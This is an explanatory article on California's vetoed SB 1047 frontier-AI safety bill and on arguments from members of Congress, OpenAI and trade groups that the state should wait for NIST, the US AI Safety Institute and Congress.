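# Calls for California's SB 1047 to wait for NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

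## SB 1047 and the federal bodies its critics pointed to

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. One of the opponents' many objections recurred in letters from members of Congress, AI companies and trade associations. They wrote that the federal government was already working on AI safety through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its new AI Safety Institute, and that California should not get ahead of it.

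### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to only a handful of companies. Until 2027, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on more data), using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From January 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. Senator Scott Wiener's office described a model over the threshold as substantially more powerful than any system then in existence in the press release that launched the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale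 Artificial Intelligence*.

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", a term with four branches:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of casualties or damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
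- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

In every case the model, or a modified copy of it, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. A developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Most of the bill's requirements applied before training. A developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the capability to shut the model down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the company's protections against critical harm, its procedure for testing for an unreasonable risk, and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and the tests had to account for people modifying the model later. The company then had to publish a redacted copy, show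 the full text to the state Attorney General on request, and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

Before releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide from the bill's supporters, explains it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. The bill did not prescribe a test or a passing score, and developers could decide how to carry out their protocols.

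The bill would also have required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General of a safety incident, meaning an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) or the critical failure of the controls around it.

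The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages or order a company to change its conduct. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, they could consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

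The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and called for a plan for a public cluster named CalCompute.

Several provisions tied the bill to federal work. The bill required developers to "consider" applicable guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute, along with industry best practice. California's own audit rules and safety guidance, due by 2027, had to be consistent with whatever those two bodies had issued. The new duties did not apply where federal law preempted (overrode) them.

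### NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the 2023 executive order

NIST is a standards and measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce, founded in 1901. Its staff work on atomic clocks, electronic health records and computer chips, among other things. NIST's *General Information* describes it as a "non-regulatory federal agency". *NIST*, an overview by the engineering society IEEE, says the agency does not regulate industries or force them to follow standards. It has no power to fine an AI company or keep a model off the market.

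NIST publishes guidance that companies may choose to use. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for identifying and handling the risks of AI systems, is voluntary, so a company does not break the law simply by ignoring it. Such guidance becomes binding only when someone with the power to make rules adopts it, which can happen in stages. In 2023, for example, President Joe Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. He also told White House officials to coordinate efforts by agencies with authority over that infrastructure to mandate all or suitable parts of the guidelines.

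That instruction was part of Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In it Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Biden also had the Commerce Department require companies to report to the government on the most powerful models they were building. (President Trump later rescinded the order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.)

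Two days after the signing, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The department placed the Institute inside NIST to support the tasks in the order by helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and by providing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks. The Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on the order at the White House. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kelly divided the Institute's work into testing new models before release, writing guidance, and research.

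Kelly said the Institute was "not a regulatory organization" because the technology was so new and changeable that the Institute had to be nimble. Kelly agreed with the interviewer, Gregory Allen, that it was identifying best practices and not telling companies what they must do. The Institute relied on voluntary commitments from the leading developers for access to unreleased models. It also had no statutory basis. In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) was supporting a Senate bill that would have given it the backing of Congress.

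The executive order did contain one binding rule related to testing. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks, had to give the government their red-team results, along with details of their training runs and of how they protected their model weights. The order did not require companies to run the tests, and it gave officials no power to hold back a model because of poor results. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that Wiener used, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under SB 1047, a developer that had to report a very large model to the federal government would also have had to assess the model, put safeguards in place and undergo an audit. Later federal policy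 on testing has stayed voluntary. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that relies on the companies' cooperation.

### From introduction to veto

According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the Institute's first leaders on 7 February 2024, the day Wiener introduced SB 1047. The next day she announced a consortium of companies, universities and other groups to support the Institute. Wiener's office presented the bill as a companion to that effort that would continue the consortium's work in California and help write its best practices into law.

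The votes and readings below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a record of each action on the bill. The letters' dates come from the letters themselves. All the votes, readings and letters date from 2024.

- 7 February: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 21 May: The state Senate passes it, 32–1. On the same day the Institute publishes its strategic vision, in which, as NIST summarized it, one core principle is that AI safety depends on science.
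- 7 August: Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, writes to Wiener in opposition.
- 11 August: Wiener answers in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).
- 15 August: Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House write to Newsom. The same day an Assembly committee approves the bill, 11–3, on condition of amendments.
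- 19 August: The amendments enter the text. Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo write to the Speaker of the Assembly, still opposed.
- 21 August: OpenAI writes to Wiener in opposition.
- 22 August: The Assembly amends the bill once more.
- 28 August: The Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- 29 August: The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes the bill.

According to Tech Policy Press, the mid-August amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped a proposed state regulator (the Frontier Model Division), and limited the Attorney General's ability to seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred. They also lowered the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended texts between the introduced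 version and the final one, so it matters which version a critic was addressing. Lofgren's first letter responded to the 3 July text. Lofgren and Eshoo's letter of 19 August came after the main changes. In it, they credited Wiener with "great improvements" but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. Newsom wrote that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting. On the federal question, the governor only partly agreed with the critics. Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence and science. As one example of such work, Newsom cited the guidance on national security risks that the AI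 Safety Institute was developing.

### What "defer to the federal government" meant

Critics who wanted California to wait seldom gave just one reason. The Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA, 2024) wrote that the science of measuring AI safety was in its infancy, and that the US AI Safety Institute could bring together experts and computing resources without straining a state's budget. OpenAI praised the knowledge of federal agencies, but also held that rules bearing on national security belonged at the federal level regardless of who had the knowledge. These claims are separate, and evidence on one may have no bearing on another.

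The *argument from immature standards* is that California should not legislate until reliable tests and standards exist. Lofgren argued, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that developers still lacked the standardized evaluations needed to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm.

The *argument from federal expertise* is that federal agencies are better equipped than a state to handle these risks. Its proponents cited the technical staff of NIST and the Institute, and the defense and intelligence agencies' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

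The *argument from federal authority* is that Congress, not the states, should set the rules for frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), who had defended other California laws against federal preemption, wrote that the federal interest in this case was substantial enough for state legislatures to "defer to the federal legislative efforts".

Each of these arguments is a reason to wait for a different event. Under the argument from immature standards, California would wait for a finished standard, from NIST or anyone else, even if no federal official ever enforced it. Under the argument from federal expertise, it would wait until an agency had the staff, money and access to test the most advanced models, whether or not that agency had published a standard. Under the argument from federal authority, only an Act of Congress would end the wait, and Congress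 could pass one before any test was ready.

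## The case made by members of Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren's first letter about SB 1047, sent to Scott Wiener on 7 August 2024, argued that the relevant standards were immature and asked California to study the subject further. She first asked the state to make way for Congress twelve days later, in a letter written with Representative Anna Eshoo after an Assembly committee had reworked the bill. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September, Lofgren said publicly that the issue belonged at the federal level.

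### Lofgren's request for further study

Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to because she was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST and has jurisdiction over AI. She had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which she and Eshoo later said led to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They also counted fifteen committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus, and said their staff were in constant contact with experts at the Commerce Department and elsewhere. When Lofgren wrote that the tests were not ready, she was describing work that her committee supervised and that state legislators could not see as closely. But her post did not let her finish that work, and she could not pass a law since Republicans controlled the House and the majority decides which bills reach a vote.

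Under SB 1047, a developer's duties and liability would have depended on whether its model could cause a critical harm, so the developer would have needed to find out. In her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren argued that no existing evaluation could determine this, and she called the technical groundwork in general "significantly underdeveloped". She concluded that requirements based on such science might not protect the public. She also wrote that the bill required companies to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist, a reading that the bill's sponsors disputed.

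Unreliable tests should also concern supporters of strict rules. Such a test can miss a dangerous ability, so that the developer releases the model and people wrongly believe it is safe. It can also raise a false alarm and keep a useful model from the public. If a case went to court, a judge would have to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care by using tests that experts did not trust.

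Lofgren also wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, citing a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on open models, and that the bill largely ignored existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She feared that developers would stop releasing models openly if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. She could point to advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, which had said in July that the government should not restrict models with widely available weights for the time being, but should watch for emerging risks. That advice concerned restrictions on open release, whereas most of SB 1047's duties, such as testing a model and installing safeguards, applied whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights.

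Lofgren ended by urging the legislature to set the bill aside for "further study and consideration". She did not mention any bill in Congress, and she cited NIST only as a source of the missing guidance. By this reasoning, California could have taken the bill up again once it had a sound evaluation from any source.

### The delegation's request for a veto

On 15 August, before the legislature had passed the bill, eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto it. The signers were Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, Roll Call reported in *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to comment on state legislation, according to *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle story republished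 by Government Technology.

They still mainly argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were in their infancy. Sunny Gandhi wrote a rebuttal, *Setting the Record Straight*, for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi took the letter's basic argument to be that people needed to know more about safety and testing before acting.

Roll Call quoted another objection from the eight, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users did with their products. They also doubted that a developer could certify certain outcomes without undermining users' rights, including their privacy. Better evaluations would not solve this problem, because a test can show what a model is able to do, but a company would have to monitor users to guarantee what they did with it. A finished NIST standard would therefore have done little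 to meet the objection, which was to the bill's design. The objection had more force against the version then before the Assembly committee, which required "reasonable assurance" from developers, than against the amended bill, which required reasonable care.

It is less clear how far the eight members asked California to defer to the federal government. *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reports that a letter the members received after the veto recalled them "citing ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies" as an alternative to state action. That phrase could refer to their letter of 15 August or to their statements as a whole. The explicit claim that states should defer came in a document of 19 August that only Lofgren and Eshoo signed.

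### When a state should defer

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote on 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, and sent Newsom a copy. They acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible but found "substantial problems" with how it was built. They now argued more broadly that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that researchers disagreed even about its scope and definitions, and they dropped their complaint that companies would have to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist. As an example of unsettled measurement, they cited work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who had argued that apparent leaps in language models' abilities may come from how researchers score the models.

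They attached a memo that the committee's Democratic staff had written for Lofgren about the amendments. They said most of the staff were scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts, and that consulting them had done much to convince the two members that the bill, even as amended, was against the national interest.

The two members had defended California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption, sometimes despite intense opposition from industry. In this case, they argued, the state should give way because the federal interest was substantial. One reason was that Congress had to protect the public and promote innovation together, at a time when the United States led China in AI and could lose that lead. Another was that AI crosses borders, so the federal government would have to negotiate any international rules. They also argued that if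 California restricted the open release of a dangerous model, someone could publish it from another state and Californians could download it.

The possibility that developers could avoid a state law by working elsewhere is a good reason to prefer a national one. It is a weaker reason to have no law in the meantime, especially in the case of SB 1047, which covered any developer doing business in California, as Wiener had told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. The argument about international rules is similarly limited. A state duty to test models would not have prevented federal officials from negotiating a treaty, although they might have found it awkward to agree to terms that conflicted with California's.

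The argument about national interest is stronger. Most of the companies affected would have had to comply wherever they trained their models, and the law firm Covington & Burling judged that the bill would probably have become the national standard in practice. In that case, legislators elected only by Californians would have decided how to balance safety and innovation for the whole country.

The same could be said of privacy, since personal data crosses state lines, large technology companies had much to lose, and Congress had not passed a general privacy law. But Lofgren and Eshoo had sided with the state on privacy. They did not explain in the letter how a state legislator could tell the two cases apart, except to say that the federal interest in this one was substantial.

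California Democrats had treated the internet similarly. In 2018 Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader in the House, appeared with Wiener to support his state bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Congress had not legislated on that subject either. Pelosi (2018), in *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, praised Wiener for taking up the cause on behalf of the American people.

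In 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws in a budget bill. California House Democrats (2025) responded with a more exact condition for deferring. In a June letter to Senate leaders, they objected to stopping states from enforcing their own rules "without any meaningful federal alternative". They wanted that alternative in place before states gave way, whereas Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to give way to legislative efforts that had yet to produce one. A member could still have consistently opposed both SB 1047 and the moratorium, since SB 1047 was a single bill about frontier models and the moratorium would have reached laws on health care, housing and much else.

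Lofgren repeated both arguments on the day of the veto. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats, she said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the issue "should be handled at the federal level". She added that Congress and the Administration were "both moving on AI governance".

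### Controlling the materials instead of the models

To address the danger that AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make one, an approach they said the letter of 15 August had already described. They reasoned that even a person with perfect instructions has to obtain materials and equipment, so controls at that point would work no matter which model supplied the instructions or where its developer was based. The controls would also avoid the problem of missing evaluations, because nobody would have to measure what a model can do.

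Gene synthesis shows how such a control might work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse to sell the sequences of a dangerous pathogen or to supply a suspicious customer. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that "robust controls" already covered many of the physical threats and that federal agencies and Congress were considering more. That was a generous description of the controls on gene synthesis. Members of Congress had written in an April 2024 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2024), that efforts to share information between companies about alarming orders had had limited impact. They wanted more investment in checking customers, especially for international orders, and regular tests in which outsiders tried to buy dangerous sequences.

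In September, Lofgren's committee took up a bill on the subject, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act. The bill provided "best practices and standards", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. Like NIST's AI guidance, these would bind a provider only if another rule made them mandatory.

California eventually adopted a binding rule itself. A California Legislature analysis of a 2026 bill, AB 1864, noted that none of the existing screening guidance was mandatory for gene synthesis providers. The bill bars manufacturers from making or selling benchtop DNA-synthesis machines in the state unless they follow the federal screening framework of September 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). It also covers companies that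 sell certain synthetic DNA. The governor approved it on 30 September 2026, according to the California Legislature's text of the act. The physical controls that Lofgren and Eshoo preferred thus ran into the same problem as SB 1047, because federal experts wrote the guidance and a state made it compulsory.

Even complete control of materials would have served only part of SB 1047's purpose. The bill also covered serious crimes by models acting with little human oversight and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which an attacker can carry out without buying any material that a regulator could track. Lofgren and Eshoo offered no comparable alternative for those cases.

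### The other members and the agencies

Pelosi, Khanna and the Republican Jay Obernolte also opposed the bill publicly but said less about federal work. Gandhi described Pelosi's statement as repeating many of the points in the delegation's letter. Khanna issued his on 13 August, according to a footnote in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). In the text reproduced in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he agreed that AI needed legislation and asked for clear labeling of AI-generated products, stronger privacy law and antitrust measures. He did not mention NIST or ask California to wait for Congress. He objected to Wiener's choice of risks and the burden on small businesses, so his statement adds little to the federal argument, though he signed the delegation's letter two days later.

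Obernolte, a California Republican, has since become the plainest advocate of federal priority among them. He defended the 2025 moratorium by arguing that the federal government "needs to go first and define where the lanes are", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward*. He still said it should "go first" in February 2026, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). By this argument, states must wait for Congress to decide which subjects belong to them, even when reliable evaluations exist. He made these remarks about a different measure, so they are poor evidence of what he thought of SB 1047 in 2024.

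NIST, the Commerce Department and the AI Safety Institute do not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047. Lofgren cited none in her first letter or in her letter with Eshoo, so the members were giving their own view of how the agencies' work bore on the bill. The closest support from inside the Institute came after the veto, when its director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke at a Reuters conference that December. She said it was hard for policymakers to recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't", as reported in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024). Her example was how easily people could "jailbreak" a model, or get around the limits its developer had set.

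Kelly's remark supports Lofgren's description of the science. Lofgren had concentrated on the lack of tests for dangerous abilities, while Kelly was talking about the protections a developer adds after finding such an ability. SB 1047 required both tests and protections. Kelly did not say whether the uncertainty was a reason for states to hold back.

### What follows from having no settled tests

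Lofgren may have been right that in August 2024 nobody had an agreed, reliable way to tell whether a model could cause a critical harm. Whether California should have waited also depends on what the law would have required, whether waiting would have produced better tests, and how much harm could have occurred in the meantime.

Some of SB 1047's duties depended on tests, above all the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without trustworthy evaluations, a company might block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and it would learn what "unreasonable" meant only from a court. Lofgren's objection is strongest here. Negligence law often works without settled standards, but that is little help to a company deciding whether to release a model that cost $100 million to train.

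The lack of evaluations is no reason to delay the duties in SB 1047 that don't depend on them. A company can protect its model weights from theft, build a way to shut a model down, publish its safety plan and report a serious incident without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is.

Lofgren and Eshoo could point to the testbeds at NIST and the federal research they had promoted as reasons to think waiting would have helped. Supporters of the bill answered that a legal duty to test would itself push companies to develop better methods. Either side could be right, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to invest in testing but also a reason to choose tests that its models will pass.

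The hardest question is what could go wrong during the wait. Lofgren answered that there was little evidence of catastrophic danger, but part of that evidence would have to come from evaluations she considered unreliable. If a test cannot confirm with confidence that a model is dangerous, a reassuring result from it is weak evidence of safety, and a shortage of alarming findings may reflect poor tests. Members who believed that the difficulty of getting materials would stop weapon-makers had a reason for calm that did not depend on testing models, but it applied far better to biological weapons than to cyberattacks.

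A federal law with the same duties would have relied on the same missing tests, so the immaturity of the science doesn't favor Congress over a state legislature. Lofgren and Eshoo's case for deferring to Congress therefore rests on their other arguments, about China, international rules and the reach of a state's law. Those arguments would have been just as strong, or as weak, if NIST had published a perfect evaluation that summer.

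Even before lawmakers can say how safe a model must be, they can require developers to publish their plans and report what goes wrong, and they can protect employees who warn the authorities. Such laws also give the people who write standards information to work from. Lofgren and Eshoo supported several such parts of SB 1047. They called its public reporting requirements a positive change that would reveal more about the "true risks" of frontier models. They supported the whistleblower protections, citing recent press reports that OpenAI had barred staff from airing safety risks. They also backed research on CalCompute, the public computing cluster, although they found its funding unclear.

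Those provisions could have formed a narrower bill, but Lofgren and Eshoo did not propose one to the Speaker. After the veto, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reminded the members of what they had supported. He urged them to lead on national protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

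## The case made by OpenAI, other developers and trade associations

Industry groups had been telling California to leave AI safety to the federal government for more than four months when Lofgren first wrote to Wiener. In a letter of 26 March 2024 to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the issue one that was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". The AI Safety Institute was then less than five months old and had not published any guidance. OpenAI joined the opponents in August, but its argument for leaving AI safety to the federal government did not depend on the state of the science.

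### OpenAI's letter of 21 August

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener two days after the main amendments entered the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported some of the bill's provisions and the goal of developing frontier models safely, but objected to regulation by a state.

Kwon began with the danger that AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SB 1047 would have addressed this danger through safety protocols, the state Attorney General and a new Board of Frontier Models inside a state agency. Kwon argued that this was a national security matter and that federal agencies had the expertise to manage it, citing the White House science office, the National Security Council, the defense and intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department with NIST and the AI Safety Institute. Kwon said that if states competed with these agencies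 for scarce experts, policy would become weaker and more fragmented. Kwon also argued that differing state laws would slow innovation, while a single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China.

OpenAI left some issues to the states, including bias in hiring, deepfakes, and infrastructure such as data centers and power plants. Kwon compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which the federal government primarily regulates. The internet is an awkward example because California had passed its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality when Congress did not act, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024).

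The point about weapons is stronger, because defense and intelligence agencies have weapons information that neither a company nor a state attorney general can look up, and a developer testing a model for nuclear risks would need their help. But SB 1047 left developers free to get that help. The agencies' knowledge is a reason against state enforcement mainly in cases that would depend on secret information, which a state court could not easily examine. Even when he vetoed the bill, Newsom rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications.

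In his letter, Kwon quoted Lofgren only for her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. He did not argue that tests or standards were immature.

### The federal efforts OpenAI named

OpenAI gave a fairly long list of federal activities as evidence that the federal government was already dealing with the risks, but only one of them put a legal duty on developers.

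| Effort | What it was | Binding on developers in August 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, G7 Hiroshima Process, Seoul Declaration | International agreements on AI safety and governance | No |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Promises on safety and evaluation by leading companies, including OpenAI | No |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Instructions to federal agencies | Only in part: developers of the most powerful models had to report on them |
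| Future of AI Innovation Act | Bill to give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress | No |
| CREATE AI Act | Bill to widen access to AI research resources | No |
| National Science Foundation AI Education Act | Bill to train more people in AI | No |

Kwon did not mention the reporting rule. The letter described the executive order as including "a series of voluntary commitments" that OpenAI had signed on to, conflating the order with promises companies had made three months earlier. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the companies' commitments to the White House and at international gatherings were voluntary.

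Kwon presented the three bills as examples of efforts "to regulate frontier AI models". According to the letter, they would have supported a testing body, shared research resources and paid for education. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) agreed that a federal law would have been best but wrote that nothing in those bills could substitute for SB 1047. OpenAI had named no federal measure, in force or proposed, that would require a developer to test a model or keep a dangerous one off the market.

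### Would California have drained federal expertise?

The claim about scarce staff depends on how many experts California would have needed, and that number fell over the summer. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a much larger state role. A Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications every year, accredited auditors, advised the Attorney General on violations and regularly updated the definition of a covered model, and it could have charged fees to cover its costs. The industry coalition said that under the version before the Senate in May, the Division would also have developed safety tests and benchmarks. An agency with those duties would have wanted to hire the same people as the AI Safety Institute.

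The August amendments removed the Division before Kwon wrote. The state would still have had to write audit rules and guidance, adjust the computing thresholds and bring lawsuits, but companies would have run the tests and private auditors would have checked their compliance. California would have needed some specialists, but far fewer. They could have started from NIST's work, since the state's guidance had to be consistent with federal guidance.

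The auditors and developers might have hired evaluators away from government. But a federal law with the same duties would have had the same effect, and OpenAI and its competitors were already recruiting people with these skills. The dilution argument is therefore a case against creating a second agency to test models, but the final bill did not create one.

Kwon also said that the federal agencies had the "resources and knowledge" to manage an AI crisis and that their expertise was "already limited". These claims are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the agencies had just enough people. In that case, a federal hiring freeze or budget cut could have harmed them as much as competition from California, and a state that relied on them would have had no protection against it.

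SIIA and CTA, trade groups for software and consumer electronics companies, made a similar point about state budgets. They thought the Institute could save states money. That point holds whether or not experts are scarce, because duplicating a testing facility wastes money. It had little bearing on the final bill's testing rules, which left the tests to the companies.

### The patchwork argument

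State laws form a patchwork only if several states pass different ones. If Covington & Burling was right that SB 1047 would probably have become the national standard in practice, companies might have had just one set of rules to follow. The industry coalition anticipated this point in May, arguing that the bill's key definitions were too unclear for other states to adopt, in which case each might write its own.

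The coalition also gave an example of conflict with federal work. The executive order had told federal agencies to develop "know your customer" expectations for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. SB 1047 would have imposed similar but different checks, so a cloud company might have had to screen one customer under two sets of rules. This is the most convincing example for the patchwork argument, because the federal government was working on the same duty. No federal rule required developers to assess their models, install safeguards or hire auditors, so California's rules on those subjects did not yet conflict with any federal rule. If Congress had later passed one, it could have overridden the state's.

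A state can also avoid duplication by counting federal compliance as compliance with its own rules. A year later, OpenAI (2025) asked California to do this for any developer that had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI's position on another California bill shows how much the patchwork argument depended on the national security argument. Reuters reported in August 2024 that OpenAI supported AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. Mowshowitz objected that this bill, too, would in practice have applied far beyond California. OpenAI's two positions were consistent, since its letter had left deepfakes to the states. But a company that sells the same product everywhere has as much trouble with fifty labeling laws as with fifty testing laws, so if patchworks were the main concern, OpenAI should have opposed both bills. Only the claim that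 weapons risks belong to the federal government explains why it treated them differently.

### The request to let NIST finish

The trade associations argued more directly about timing. On 8 May, ten of them, including CalChamber, SIIA and TechNet, wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee. At the time, the bill required developers to incorporate "covered guidance", which included industry best practices, and the groups replied that the industry was still trying to define a highly capable model. SIIA (2024) and the other signers wrote that it would make more sense to let NIST "complete its work first", after which California could consider safety protocols tied to NIST's standards.

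The groups did not say when NIST's work would be complete. The executive order had given the agency 270 days to write its guidelines, which put the deadline in late July. Waiting for those guidelines would have meant a delay of less than three months, and the legislature would not take its final votes until the end of August. The groups may instead have meant reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, which had no predictable completion date.

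Unlike OpenAI, the coalition cited the reporting rule in the executive order. It presented the rule as evidence that the federal government was already acting on the most dangerous models, and predicted that SB 1047 would confuse developers about which standards applied. It also wanted NIST and ISO, an international standards body, to have authority over any standards the proposed Frontier Model Division wrote.

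On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the national business lobby, wrote to Newsom that the bill's requirements were "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". It did not name any of those efforts, and most of its letter was about open-source AI and small businesses.

The existence of a federal program on the same subject is not enough to show that SB 1047 would have duplicated it. A company that tests its models voluntarily with the Institute could use the same results to meet a legal duty to test, so the duty might add little cost. In June, the Assembly committee similarly judged that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. SB 1047 would have made this work mandatory and penalized developers who neglected it, which the federal government had not done.

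As the vote approached, CalChamber and its allies used CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators on 23 August, to answer the complaint that Congress was too dysfunctional to act. They pointed to the draft guidance that the Institute had published in July. Two weeks later, when it asked Newsom for a veto, CalChamber called the same documents "safety standards that were just released". If they were finished standards, California no longer had to wait for them, and if they were drafts, the federal government had not yet produced what the coalition had asked California to wait for.

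In their veto request, the groups also offered to support a California executive order or bill the following year, "perhaps building on" the Institute's work. CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the offer after the veto. Although the groups insisted that AI safety was a global issue that needed federal solutions, they accepted that California could legislate once it had federal standards to use. OpenAI's letter made no such allowance for a state law on frontier models.

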